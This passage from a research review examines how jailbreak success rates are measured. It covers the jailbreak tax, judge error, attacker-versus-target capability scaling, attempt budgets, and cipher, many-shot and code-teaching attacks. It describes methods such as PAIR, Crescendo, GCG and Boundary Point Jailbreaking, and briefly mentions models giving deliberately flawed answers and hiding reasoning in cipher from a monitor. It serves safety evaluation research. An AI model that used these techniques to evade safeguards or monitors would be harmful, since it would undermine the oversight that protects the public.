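Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave this loss of quality its name in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Judging whether a harmful answer is any good takes expertise that the judge and the researcher may both lack, so to measure the loss they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. For some tests, they instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse all questions about mathematics or biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking,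 which triggered the model's own refusals. As a control, they also reworded the problems to be about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those that the model could still solve in this form.

They compare the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions that it answers with the accuracy of the same model before it learned to refuse:

tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

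A model that normally solves 90% of the problems, and 45% of those it answers under a jailbreak, has paid a tax of 50%. In these terms, the ability of a jailbroken model is its baseline ability times (1 − tax), so

P(useful) = P(comply) × baseline ability × (1 − tax)

General capability raises the baseline by definition. Whether it also lowers the tax is an empirical question.

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack and found that the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, varied widely. Accuracy barely fell when they fine-tuned the refusals away or filled the prompt with examples of compliance. It fell much more, by up to 92% in mathematics, when another language model rewrote the request. Two attacks of this kind got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, and jailbreaks lowered that model's accuracy by up to 26%. Across attacks, the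 team found no clear relation between the success rate and the tax.

They also found no sign that the tax is lower for more capable models. It was about as high for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters as for the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion. Harder mathematics problems did not carry a higher tax than easy ones either. If this held generally, a more capable model would give an attacker more only because its baseline performance is higher.

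### The tax on newer models

A year later, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They gave five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, five multiple-choice tests, mostly of biology, under 28 jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked Anthropic's deployed safeguards, and 19 used ciphers, in which the attacker encodes the request. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

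Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its baseline accuracy (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, with reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points). The table gives both models' accuracy on each test, with the jailbroken figures averaged over the 28 attacks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, no jailbreak | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, no jailbreak | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
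| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP (hazardous biology) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Most of the loss for Opus 4.6 comes from CloningScenarios. The loss averages 7.7% across all five tests, but about 3.5% on the other four. The unjailbroken scores on CloningScenarios are all multiples of 1/33, so the test seems to have only 33 questions, and the overall average depends heavily on them.

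The comparison probably understates Haiku 4.5's loss, because a model that can't follow a jailbroken question can still guess. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. After subtracting 25 points from each GPQA score, Haiku's loss rises from 39% to 64%, while Opus's rises only from 6% to 8%. This correction assumes that the models guess when they can't follow a question, which they may not always do.

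Ciphers explain much of the trend. In a sample of transcripts, Zhu and colleagues found that models that decoded the question more often also answered more accurately (a correlation of 0.79), and that Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Some attacks therefore work only on a capable target. The tax from other attacks, such as role-play, fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the next model, Sonnet 4, and then stayed below 10%, so an average over a different mix of attacks would show a different slope.

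The mix of attacks may also explain the disagreement with Nikolić and colleagues. In their study, the attacks that reduced accuracy most used a language model to rewrite the prompt. A stronger target model is better at decoding a cipher, but it can't recover a number that the attacker's model dropped from a mathematics problem. Lost information probably isn't the full explanation, though, because Nikolić and colleagues told the attacker's model not to change the question itself. The two studies also used different families of models, and only Zhu and colleagues searched for the best way to put each question.

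### Recall, reasoning and longer tasks

The jailbreak tax also depends on whether the attacker's question requires recall or reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning helps on each test by comparing a model's accuracy with and without reasoning before it answers. Reasoning added about 1 percentage point on WMDP, which mostly tests recall, and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy relative to baseline by 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

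The pattern was clearest among the stronger models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Jailbreaks reduced their performance most on the tests where reasoning helps most, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For Haiku 4.5 the correlation was 0.30, perhaps because it often failed to decode the question and so never reasoned about it. These correlations are based on only five tests, which also differ in length and subject, and Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive.

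A preliminary experiment with longer tasks supports the same conclusion. The team gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks that required searching the web and delegating work to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8–15% for Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice tests. For the cipher attacks, the team told the model to write all its working in cipher, as an attacker would need it to do to hide from a monitor, but it only partly did so. A better-designed attack might reduce the score less.

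So the tax still affects even the strongest models on some work, but a defender can't count on it. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Their main reason is an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which searches for text that gets a request past the classifiers guarding a model. On three protected models, 92–100% of test exchanges using the attack got past Anthropic's classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. The 92–100% figure isn't quite P(comply), since an exchange in which the model itself refuses could also get past a classifier.

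The study also covers only one developer's models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. It measures the tax separately from whether each jailbreak works, so one can't multiply its figures by a compliance rate from the same experiment to get P(useful). Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat the current classifiers.

### What the same success rate gives an attacker

A model's ability affects how much it helps an attacker, even when two models comply equally often. Suppose that jailbreaks get Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each to comply 20% of the time, and that jailbroken accuracy on GPQA Diamond is a fair stand-in for the quality of a harmful answer. A judge that counts non-refusals would score the two models as equally robust. But the attacker would get a useful answer in 8% of attempts with Haiku (0.20 × 0.391) and 17% with Opus (0.20 × 0.873).

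If the developer reduced the rate for Opus to 15%, it could announce an improvement in robustness, but attackers would still get useful answers 13% of the time. The rate would have to fall to 9% before attackers did no better with Opus than with Haiku. This comparison doesn't account for how much more harm a very good answer could do than a passable one.

The tax widens this gap. Without a jailbreak, Opus answers 1.4 times as many GPQA Diamond questions correctly as Haiku does, and with one it answers 2.2 times as many.

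Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, observed something similar on a harmful task, although without a jailbreak. They told models to try to deceive a simulated victim in a phishing conversation. Four open models complied in at least 96% of conversations, so a success rate would hardly distinguish them. But their average scores for persuasion and related skills, on a scale from 0 to 5, ranged from 1.61 for Llama 3.3 to 2.89 for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. Llama 3.3 was also the grader, so if it favoured its own conversations, the true gap would be larger.

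In another test, Zhou and colleagues used only the harmful questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely. This holds willingness fixed, so the test compares only ability. The reasoning models' answers again scored as more helpful to the person asking.

Some responses are neither refusals nor signs of inability. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but contain deliberate, subtle errors. The model could have helped and appears to comply, but its answer is useless to the attacker. More capable models write such answers better, and no output-only monitor in the study detected them. A judge would count these answers as successful attacks, which makes a capable model look less safe than it is. Probes of the model's internal activity did detect the behaviour,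 but outsiders can't run them on a closed model.

### Whether success rates from different judges are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They treat a success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial. It estimates the probability that a certain kind of attack achieves a certain kind of goal, by a stated definition of success. Two rates are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability.

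A comparison by Huang and colleagues fails on coherence because it gave two attacks different numbers of tries. They reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an established attack. They took one answer to each request for the established attack, but drew 392 for their own and kept the most promising. If a single try works only 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 independent tries works is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

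Averaging the scores of repeated answers also gives different results from taking the best score when every model faces the same test. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) therefore used both measures for the ten answers sampled for each jailbreak prompt.

A rate can also fail as a measurement because the judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The success rate that the judge reports is then, on average,

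E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally unsafe systems, where half of the attacks on each succeed (α = 0.5). The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet it reports an attack success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply that it catches 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Using the same judge for every model therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison, even if its overall accuracy is the same for each.

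The three imaginary models are an extreme case of this problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often attackers get useful answers, but uses a judge that counts every non-refusal as a success. The judge never misses a useful answer, but among the attempts that give the attacker nothing useful, it wrongly counts 88% as successes for the small model, 38% for the medium one and 1% for the large one. This error rate falls as capability rises, which alone makes the models appear to improve steadily even though the rate of useful answers rises and then falls.

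Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking of real models. Chouldechova and colleagues point to results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who scored the same attack with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the more capable model looked easier to jailbreak. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the order. Two models can't establish a trend, but a capabilities correlation is built from comparisons like this one.

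The requests can cause a similar error. Chu and colleagues used ten prompts that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. A model that answered those last two would have received a lower safety score without doing anything wrong.

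They recommend that researchers define success before choosing a judge and report the judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack. Researchers can then use those rates to solve the equation above for α and compare the corrected figures.

The corrections could be large. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels of answers from four open models under attack. The labels record only whether the model went along with the request, so they measure willingness. Even on this simpler question, the judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. In one comparison, an attack that tries many slight variations of a prompt had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

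"Little better than chance" doesn't describe these judges in general, because the human labellers saw only answers that StrongREJECT's judge had already marked as harmful. That sample leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. Some attacks also made up to 10,000 attempts per request, enough for even a careful judge to produce some false positives.

The judges' accuracy depended on which model wrote the answers, and this result matters more for comparisons across models. HarmBench's judge correctly classified about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to undisguised requests and about 58% of those from a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. On average, the smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge. If that holds more widely, judge error varies with capability and can bias a capabilities correlation. The direction of the bias depends on whether the extra mistakes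 are false alarms or missed successes, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

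## How strong the attacker is relative to the model attacked

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate depends on the attacker. Many jailbreak methods use a language model to write the prompts. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, note that earlier studies mostly used models with little safety training, such as Vicuna 13B or Mixtral 8x7B, because better-guarded models tend to refuse the task. Such an attack is adaptive, but the attacker does not become more skilled as newer target models are released.

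If more capable models are better at recognising disguised requests, Mixtral's prompts will work less often as models improve, and the benchmark will show robustness rising even if developers do no further safety work. The improvement is real against people who attack with Mixtral, but an attacker can switch to a newer model.

In their preprint, Ren and colleagues mention the argument that attackers improve along with defenders, and that greater intelligence alone therefore doesn't make robustness easier to achieve. They say nobody should rely on this argument, among others, without data. Panfilov and colleagues collected some of that data.

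### Attackers and targets of different strengths

Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. The 29 targets included open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Vicuna families, and closed models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The attackers were 22 of the open models. The team first fine-tuned the attackers not to refuse, so that unwillingness to write jailbreaks wouldn't be mistaken for inability. The fine-tuning changed each attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by at most 4 percentage points.

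The attackers used four published methods. In PAIR and TAP, the attacker revises its prompt after reading the target's answer. Crescendo spreads the attack over a longer conversation, and PAP writes each prompt from scratch. The team took the first 50 requests in HarmBench and allowed up to 25 attempts at each. A request counted as a success if HarmBench's judge accepted any of the answers. For each pair of attacker and target, the team kept the success rate of the best method.

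An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Panfilov and colleagues report the rank correlation as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. Success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the exam, such as psychology, and less with scores on science and engineering. They speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion, but acknowledge that multiple-choice questions don't measure it directly.

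Part of the correlation comes from the attacker's ability to follow instructions. The attacker must write its prompts in a set format, and an attempt that breaks the format counts as a failure. A small model can therefore score badly even if it is good at deception.

More capable targets were harder to jailbreak, as measured by the highest success rate that any attacker achieved against each target. This rate declined gradually as the target's score approached 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and fell quickly beyond that. An S-shaped curve accounts for 83% of the variation (R²), after the team excluded four early Llama models that didn't fit.

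Each pair's result comes from only 50 requests. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that even with 150 requests, a measured rate of 50% is consistent with a true rate from 42% to 58%. Averages over many pairs vary less, but all the pairs share the same 50 requests. Panfilov and colleagues therefore repeated the PAIR attacks with 50 requests from ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests. Success rates were substantially higher but still rose with the attacker's capability.

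### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues summarise these results with the capability gap, which is the attacker's capability minus the target's. They measure it in log-odds. The log-odds, or logit, of a proportion *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 50% and changes quickly as *p* nears 0 or 1. The gap is

gap = logit(attacker's MMLU-Pro score) − logit(target's MMLU-Pro score)

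and the team fits a straight line to the success rate, also in log-odds:

logit(ASR) = *k* × gap + *b*

The slope *k* describes how fast the success rate rises as the attacker becomes more capable relative to the target. The intercept *b* gives the success rate when the two are equally capable.

To forecast how human attackers will fare against future models, the team assumes a human would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro, and uses *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. For a target that scores 0.62, the gap is 2.18 − 0.49 = 1.69. The log-odds of success are then 1.73 × 1.69 − 0.79 = 2.13, which is a success rate of 89%. The table shows the same calculation for stronger targets, and for an attacker that is always as capable as its target.

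| Target's score | Gap for an attacker at 0.898 | ASR, attacker at 0.898 | ASR, attacker equal to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 1.69 | 89% | 31% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% | 31% |

Safety training is the same in every row, because *k* and *b* don't change. A developer who tested these three models against the same attacker could still report that attack success fell from 89% to 11%. If the attacker improved as much as the models did, attack success would stay the same.

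The formula also implies that a deployed model becomes less safe as attackers improve, even if the model itself doesn't change. If a target scores 0.62 and the best available attacker improves from 0.40 to 0.62 to 0.80, the predicted success rate rises from 9% to 31% to 68%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to retest deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

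The exact percentages are not very reliable. The team says its forecast uses the median trend across targets, without the four outliers. But its appendix lists a separate fit for each target, and 19 of the 23 remaining targets have a positive *b*. With the median values from these fits (*b* = 1.23 and *k* = 1.45), the human attacker would succeed 98%, 77% and 53% of the time against the three targets in the table. Success still falls as targets improve, but the human would beat the strongest target about half the time instead of one time in nine. The appendix fits use fewer attack methods than the main results, but that should lower *b*, so it can't explain the difference.

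The forecast also depends on the definition of the gap. Panfilov and colleagues tried four, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores fitted the data slightly better than the difference in log-odds (an average R² of 0.66 against 0.64). By the ratio, a human scoring 0.898 is 0.37 ahead of a target scoring 0.62, but only 0.11 behind a target with a perfect score. Attack success would therefore fall only a little further once targets had overtaken humans. The team prefers log-odds because they expect it to separate models better near the top of the scale, but they had few models in that range to test this.

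### Whether the target's capability matters as much as the attacker's

By using the capability gap, Panfilov and colleagues assume that an improvement in the target cancels an equal improvement in the attacker. They have better evidence for the effect of the attacker's capability than for the target's. When 22 attackers face the same target, its safety training is constant, so the differences in success must come from the attackers. But safety training can vary along with capability when the team compares different targets.

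The fits for individual targets allow a rough check. Take an attacker at 0.62 and the five targets from the Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 releases. The published coefficients imply these success rates:

| Target | MMLU-Pro score | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.17 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.32 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.60 | 80% |

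The rate shows no clear trend across these models. If only the gap mattered, it would have fallen from 76% for the smallest model to about 15% for the last one, based on the median slope. For each of the seven Qwen 2.5 targets, the rate, calculated the same way, is at least 89%. Among these open models, a more capable target did little to stop a strong attacker.

The steep fall in vulnerability comes mostly from the closed models, which all outscore every attacker in the study. These models also come from different developers, who may have invested more in safety, and they faced fewer kinds of attack. To save money, the team did not run Crescendo or PAP against closed targets, and ran TAP only with the strongest attackers. Crescendo and PAP were the methods that did relatively well against robust targets. Since a target's vulnerability is the highest success rate any attack achieved, leaving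 out two methods can only make the closed models look safer.

One result does support the assumption. The team fitted a curve to the Qwen 2.5 targets, and it closely predicted attackers' success against the closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. The developers' safety work alone would be unlikely to put the closed models on a curve fitted to Qwen models. But the fits for o3, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro explain less than half of the variation between attackers, so the match is looser for individual models. It's reasonable to conclude that weak attackers fail against strong targets, but less certain how much of this comes from the targets' general capability.

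### The four outliers and the added system prompt

The four models the team excluded (the three Llama 2 chat models and Llama 3 8B) were all much harder to jailbreak than their scores predict. The best comparison is between Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, which have the same developer and size and almost the same score (0.40 and 0.41). According to the team's fits, an attacker as capable as its target would succeed 14% of the time against Llama 3 8B and 39% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B.

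General capability can't explain this difference, so something in the training probably does. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 8B had adversarial training, meaning its developer trained it on examples of attacks. They also point out that Llama 2 models are known to refuse some harmless requests, so part of those models' robustness may come from refusing too much. Later Llama models returned to the trend.

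These models are evidence that safety training can move a model well off the capability trend, and that a jailbreak benchmark can detect the difference. The R² of 0.83 covers only models that follow the trend fairly well, so it doesn't measure how well capability predicts vulnerability across all models.

The team also gave all 29 targets the safety-minded system prompt written for Llama 2, so that they would start with a shared notion of safety. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. A more capable model may be better at following these instructions. If so, some of the trend reflects how well models obey a safety prompt, and the trend would be weaker for developers who don't use one. The prompt could also favour the Llama 2 models, since it was written for them.

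System prompts can greatly affect how often attacks succeed, and not always in the expected direction. Beyer and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B with GCG, an automated search. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with the developer's recommended template, but on 47% when they removed the system message. They used a different attack and a different system message from Panfilov and colleagues, so their experiment doesn't show which way the Llama 2 prompt shifted Panfilov and colleagues' results. A shift of 30 points could easily hide or create a trend if its size varied with capability.

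### Why two studies of the same benchmark disagree

Panfilov and colleagues incorrectly describe their finding about targets as consistent with that of Ren and colleagues. Ren and colleagues' correlations for HarmBench jailbreaks run weakly in the opposite direction, with more capable models tending to be easier to jailbreak.

| | Ren and colleagues | Panfilov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 22 to 26 open chat models, up to spring 2024 | 29 open and closed models, up to spring 2025 |
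| Prompts | The same for every target | Written for each target, with up to 25 attempts |
| Score for a target | Failure rate of one set of attacks | Highest success rate of any attacker |
| System prompt | Benchmark's default settings | Llama 2 safety prompt |
| More capable targets | Slightly easier to jailbreak | Harder to jailbreak |

The claim of agreement probably comes from a misread sign. Panfilov and colleagues describe the earlier result as a negative correlation between capability and jailbreak success. The correlations are negative, but Ren and colleagues calculated them with the attack failure rate, not the success rate. The two sets of results still differ when the signs are read correctly.

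The type of attack may account for some of the difference. TAP appears in both studies, but only Panfilov and colleagues had an attacker write new prompts for each target. A weak target may seem safe because it fails to follow a long, elaborate prompt, but an attacker that can try again may find a simpler wording that works. Fixed prompts would then make weak models look safer than adaptive prompts do.

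Panfilov and colleagues' newer models may explain more of the difference between the two studies' results, mainly because they cover a wider range of capability. Llama 3 70B, which was near the top of Ren and colleagues' sample, scores 0.58 on MMLU-Pro, so almost their whole sample falls in the range where Panfilov and colleagues saw only a gradual decline in vulnerability. In that range, differences in developers' safety training could easily outweigh the effect of capability, and a sample of 22 models could show a weak correlation of either sign. The steep decline begins at about 0.62, and Ren and colleagues had few or no models scoring that high.

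The four outliers, all of which Ren and colleagues included, probably had some effect on the correlation, but not enough to reverse a strong trend. Robust but not very capable models would push the correlation in the negative direction. But two of the four, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, have capability scores of −1.86 and 1.10 on a scale that runs from −7.56 to 4.85, and models near the middle of the ranking have little influence on a rank correlation, however robust they are.

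The effect of the system prompt is harder to judge. If stronger models follow a safety prompt better, adding one would push the correlation in the direction Panfilov and colleagues found. Rerunning their attacks without the prompt would test this. On present evidence, the two studies mostly describe different parts of the capability range, with different attacks, and neither refutes the other.

### The number of attempts

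An attacker can also make up for a lack of skill by trying more often. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 2% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. A model that looks almost perfectly safe when tested with one attempt can therefore be easy to jailbreak for someone who has a few hours to keep trying.

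The attempt budget also affects comparisons between models. Suppose an attempt works 2% of the time on an older model and 0.5% of the time on a newer one. With a single attempt per request, the two would be hard to distinguish on a benchmark with 50 requests. With 100 attempts, the success rates are 87% and 39%, which looks like great progress. With 1,000 attempts, both rates are above 99%, and the models look about equally vulnerable. A capabilities correlation calculated at one budget may not hold at another, because differences between models are hard to see when success rates are close to 0% or 100%.

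Real attempts are not independent, so extra attempts usually help less than the formula suggests. If half the requests succeed on 4% of attempts and the other half never do, the average is still 2%, but only 49% of requests succeed within 100 attempts. Extrapolating from a single-attempt rate can therefore exaggerate the danger. Panfilov and colleagues cite work by Hughes and colleagues in which the success rate followed a power law in the number of attempts.

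The number of attempts counted also determines how much the attacker's judge matters. In PAIR, a judge model scores each answer to guide the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and swapped the judge. Better judges gave higher success rates when only the judge's top-ranked attempt counted, because they picked better prompts, but the choice of judge made almost no difference when all 25 attempts counted. A study that counts one attempt per request therefore partly measures how well the attacker can pick out its best prompt.

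Beyer and colleagues criticize researchers for often comparing success rates from one attempt with success rates from many. Attacks with the same number of attempts can also differ in effort. By their count, GCG with its default settings runs the model about 256,000 times to produce one final prompt. PAIR can need up to 60 answers from the target and another 60 from the attacker. At 500 tokens per answer, and one run per token, that is about 60,000 runs, not counting the judge. A table could list GCG as one attempt and PAIR as 60, although GCG does more computation. Effort can also be measured by how many hours experts spend or how much money an attack costs.

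### When attackers and defenders both add compute

Since developers can also put more resources into defence, it is more useful to compare how much each side gains from additional resources. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They mostly used classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as spam and not spam. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, so no judge is needed to score it, and even very small models can do the task. Their models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, and their attacks added text to the input to change the model's answer.

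Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack almost always succeeded against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model more than 50 times the size of another was easier to fool. The team also tested chat models from the Qwen 2.5 family on StrongREJECT's harmful requests, and their robustness improved steadily with size. These models had already received safety training, which may explain the difference. To keep competence from affecting the comparison, the team tested the attack on each model using only requests it had refused beforehand.

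Howe and colleagues then adversarially trained classifiers over several rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model and trained it on both the successful and unsuccessful attacks. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach the same robustness.

The team examined how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender uses more compute for training. For every model size they studied, when the defender's compute doubled, the attacker needed less than double the compute to keep that rate. The attacker therefore gains an advantage when both sides double their compute.

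The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If the trend continued, a large enough model with adversarial training would take more compute to attack than to defend. That is a long extrapolation from spam filters with at most 12 billion parameters, and it assumes that the defender has trained against the type of attack used. When the team moved the added text from the end of the input to the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size. When they inserted the text shortly before the end, only the larger models kept most of their robustness.

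With reasoning models, both the attacker and the target can also use more compute by thinking longer about each prompt. Panfilov and colleagues cite Zaremba and colleagues, who found that attacks succeed less often when the target reasons more, and Boreiko and colleagues, who found that attacks succeed more often when more compute is used to generate them. They also cite Kritz and colleagues, who found that the most capable attacker models do about as well as experienced human testers.

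Panfilov and colleagues used reasoning models only as targets, and the closed models never faced an attacker as capable as themselves. If more capable models continue to make better attackers, reasoning models would be stronger attackers than any the team used, and the low success rates against o3 and similar targets are best read as lower bounds on what stronger attackers could achieve. MMLU-Pro might also understate an attacker's skill. Training a weak model specifically to write jailbreaks, as some researchers do, could make it a strong attacker without raising its MMLU-Pro score, although Panfilov and colleagues note that such models often do poorly against targets newer than those they trained on.

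## Attacks that work better on more capable models

So far, a more capable target has made attacks harder or made little difference. But some attacks require the target itself to do something demanding. In an encoding attack, the target has to decode the request. A many-shot attack fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, and the target has to pick up the pattern. An attack in a rare language works only if the target knows the language. In prompt injection, the target has to find and carry out an instruction buried in other text.

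A model that can't do these things is safe from the attack only because it doesn't understand the request. On a benchmark of such attacks, the weakest models would have the lowest attack success rates, so capability would appear to harm safety. This differs from cases where a weak model understands the request but scores as safe because its answer is useless.

### Safety training that covers less than the model can do

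*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the standard explanation, mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow instructions in forms where it hasn't been trained to refuse.

They tried 30 jailbreaks and labelled each answer by hand as on-topic help, a refusal or unclear. The table compares two of the attacks on 32 harmful requests.

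| Attack | Target | Helped | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| Encoded request | GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Role-play | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Role-play | GPT-4 | 75% | 19% | 6% |

GPT-4, the more capable model, looks less safe than GPT-3.5 Turbo under the encoded attack and safer under role-play. Wei and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand the code, partly because it also failed on a harmless request in the same code. Only three of its 32 answers to the attack were clear, and one of those three helped the attacker. GPT-4 helped with 11 of 32, about the same proportion as one in three. Three answers are far too few to measure a refusal rate, but they don't suggest that the weaker model was better at refusing requests it understood.

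At least one jailbreak worked for each of the 32 requests on both models, so an attacker who could try every jailbreak would have found no difference between the models.

Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't prevent jailbreaks, since safety training has to cover each new ability a model gains. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter has to be able to read a code to block requests written in it.

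### Learning from a long prompt

The evidence on many-shot attacks comes from Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They found that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 in their tests of malicious requests, while 256 worked consistently. To describe the trend, they used the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a harmful response, which falls as the attack becomes more effective:

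−E[log P(harmful response)] = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples in the prompt, and *C*, α and *K* are constants fitted to each model. The exponent α describes how fast the model learns from the examples. Across five model sizes in the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have a larger α and so needed fewer examples.

A small difference in α can greatly change the number of examples an attack requires. If *K* is zero, bringing the left-hand side down to a level *L* takes (*C*/*L*)^(1/α) examples. Suppose that *C*/*L* is 10, and that α is 0.5 for one model and 0.6 for a more capable one. The attack then takes 100 examples on the first model and about 46 on the second. Anil and colleagues found that standard safety training increased the number of examples needed but did not lower α. If such training doubled *C* for both models, the attack would take 400 and about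 147 examples, so the more capable model would still be easier to attack.

The comparison of model sizes uses probabilities rather than attack success rates. Anil and colleagues also found that learning from examples follows the same kind of curve on harmless tasks. So their result is good evidence that larger models learn faster from a prompt, but less direct evidence of how often a larger model would comply. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes the weakness as general among models with enough parameters and a long enough context window, but it reproduced the curve on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which can't show whether the weakness grows with size.

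### Codes of adjustable difficulty

Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, studied an attack that teaches the target model a made-up code within the prompt. They varied the code's difficulty to find the level at which each model was most vulnerable. The attack worked best on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini at intermediate difficulty. These models usually refused when the code was easy, and produced gibberish or unhelpful replies when it was very hard.

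On 35 HarmBench requests, with six attempts at each, the attack had a higher peak success rate against the more capable model in a family. Huang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are "more severely jailbroken" by this attack. Their larger test, on 320 requests, gives much weaker support for that conclusion. The table also shows how often at least one of 11 existing codes worked.

| Target | Code taught in the prompt | Any of 11 existing codes |
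|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 28.1% |

The new attack did not work consistently better or worse on more capable models. It worked slightly less often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini, even with a few more attempts per request. The existing codes worked less often on the more capable Claude models but almost twice as often on the more capable GPT model. So even among encoding attacks, whether an attack works better on more capable models depends on the code and the developer.

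As an alternative to mismatched generalization, Huang and colleagues also suggest that translating to and from the code uses up much of the model's limited computation, leaving less for recognising harm. If they are right, a more capable model should cope better with any given code, and the attacker will need a harder one. If the problem is instead a gap in safety training, extra capability won't help until the developer fills the gap.

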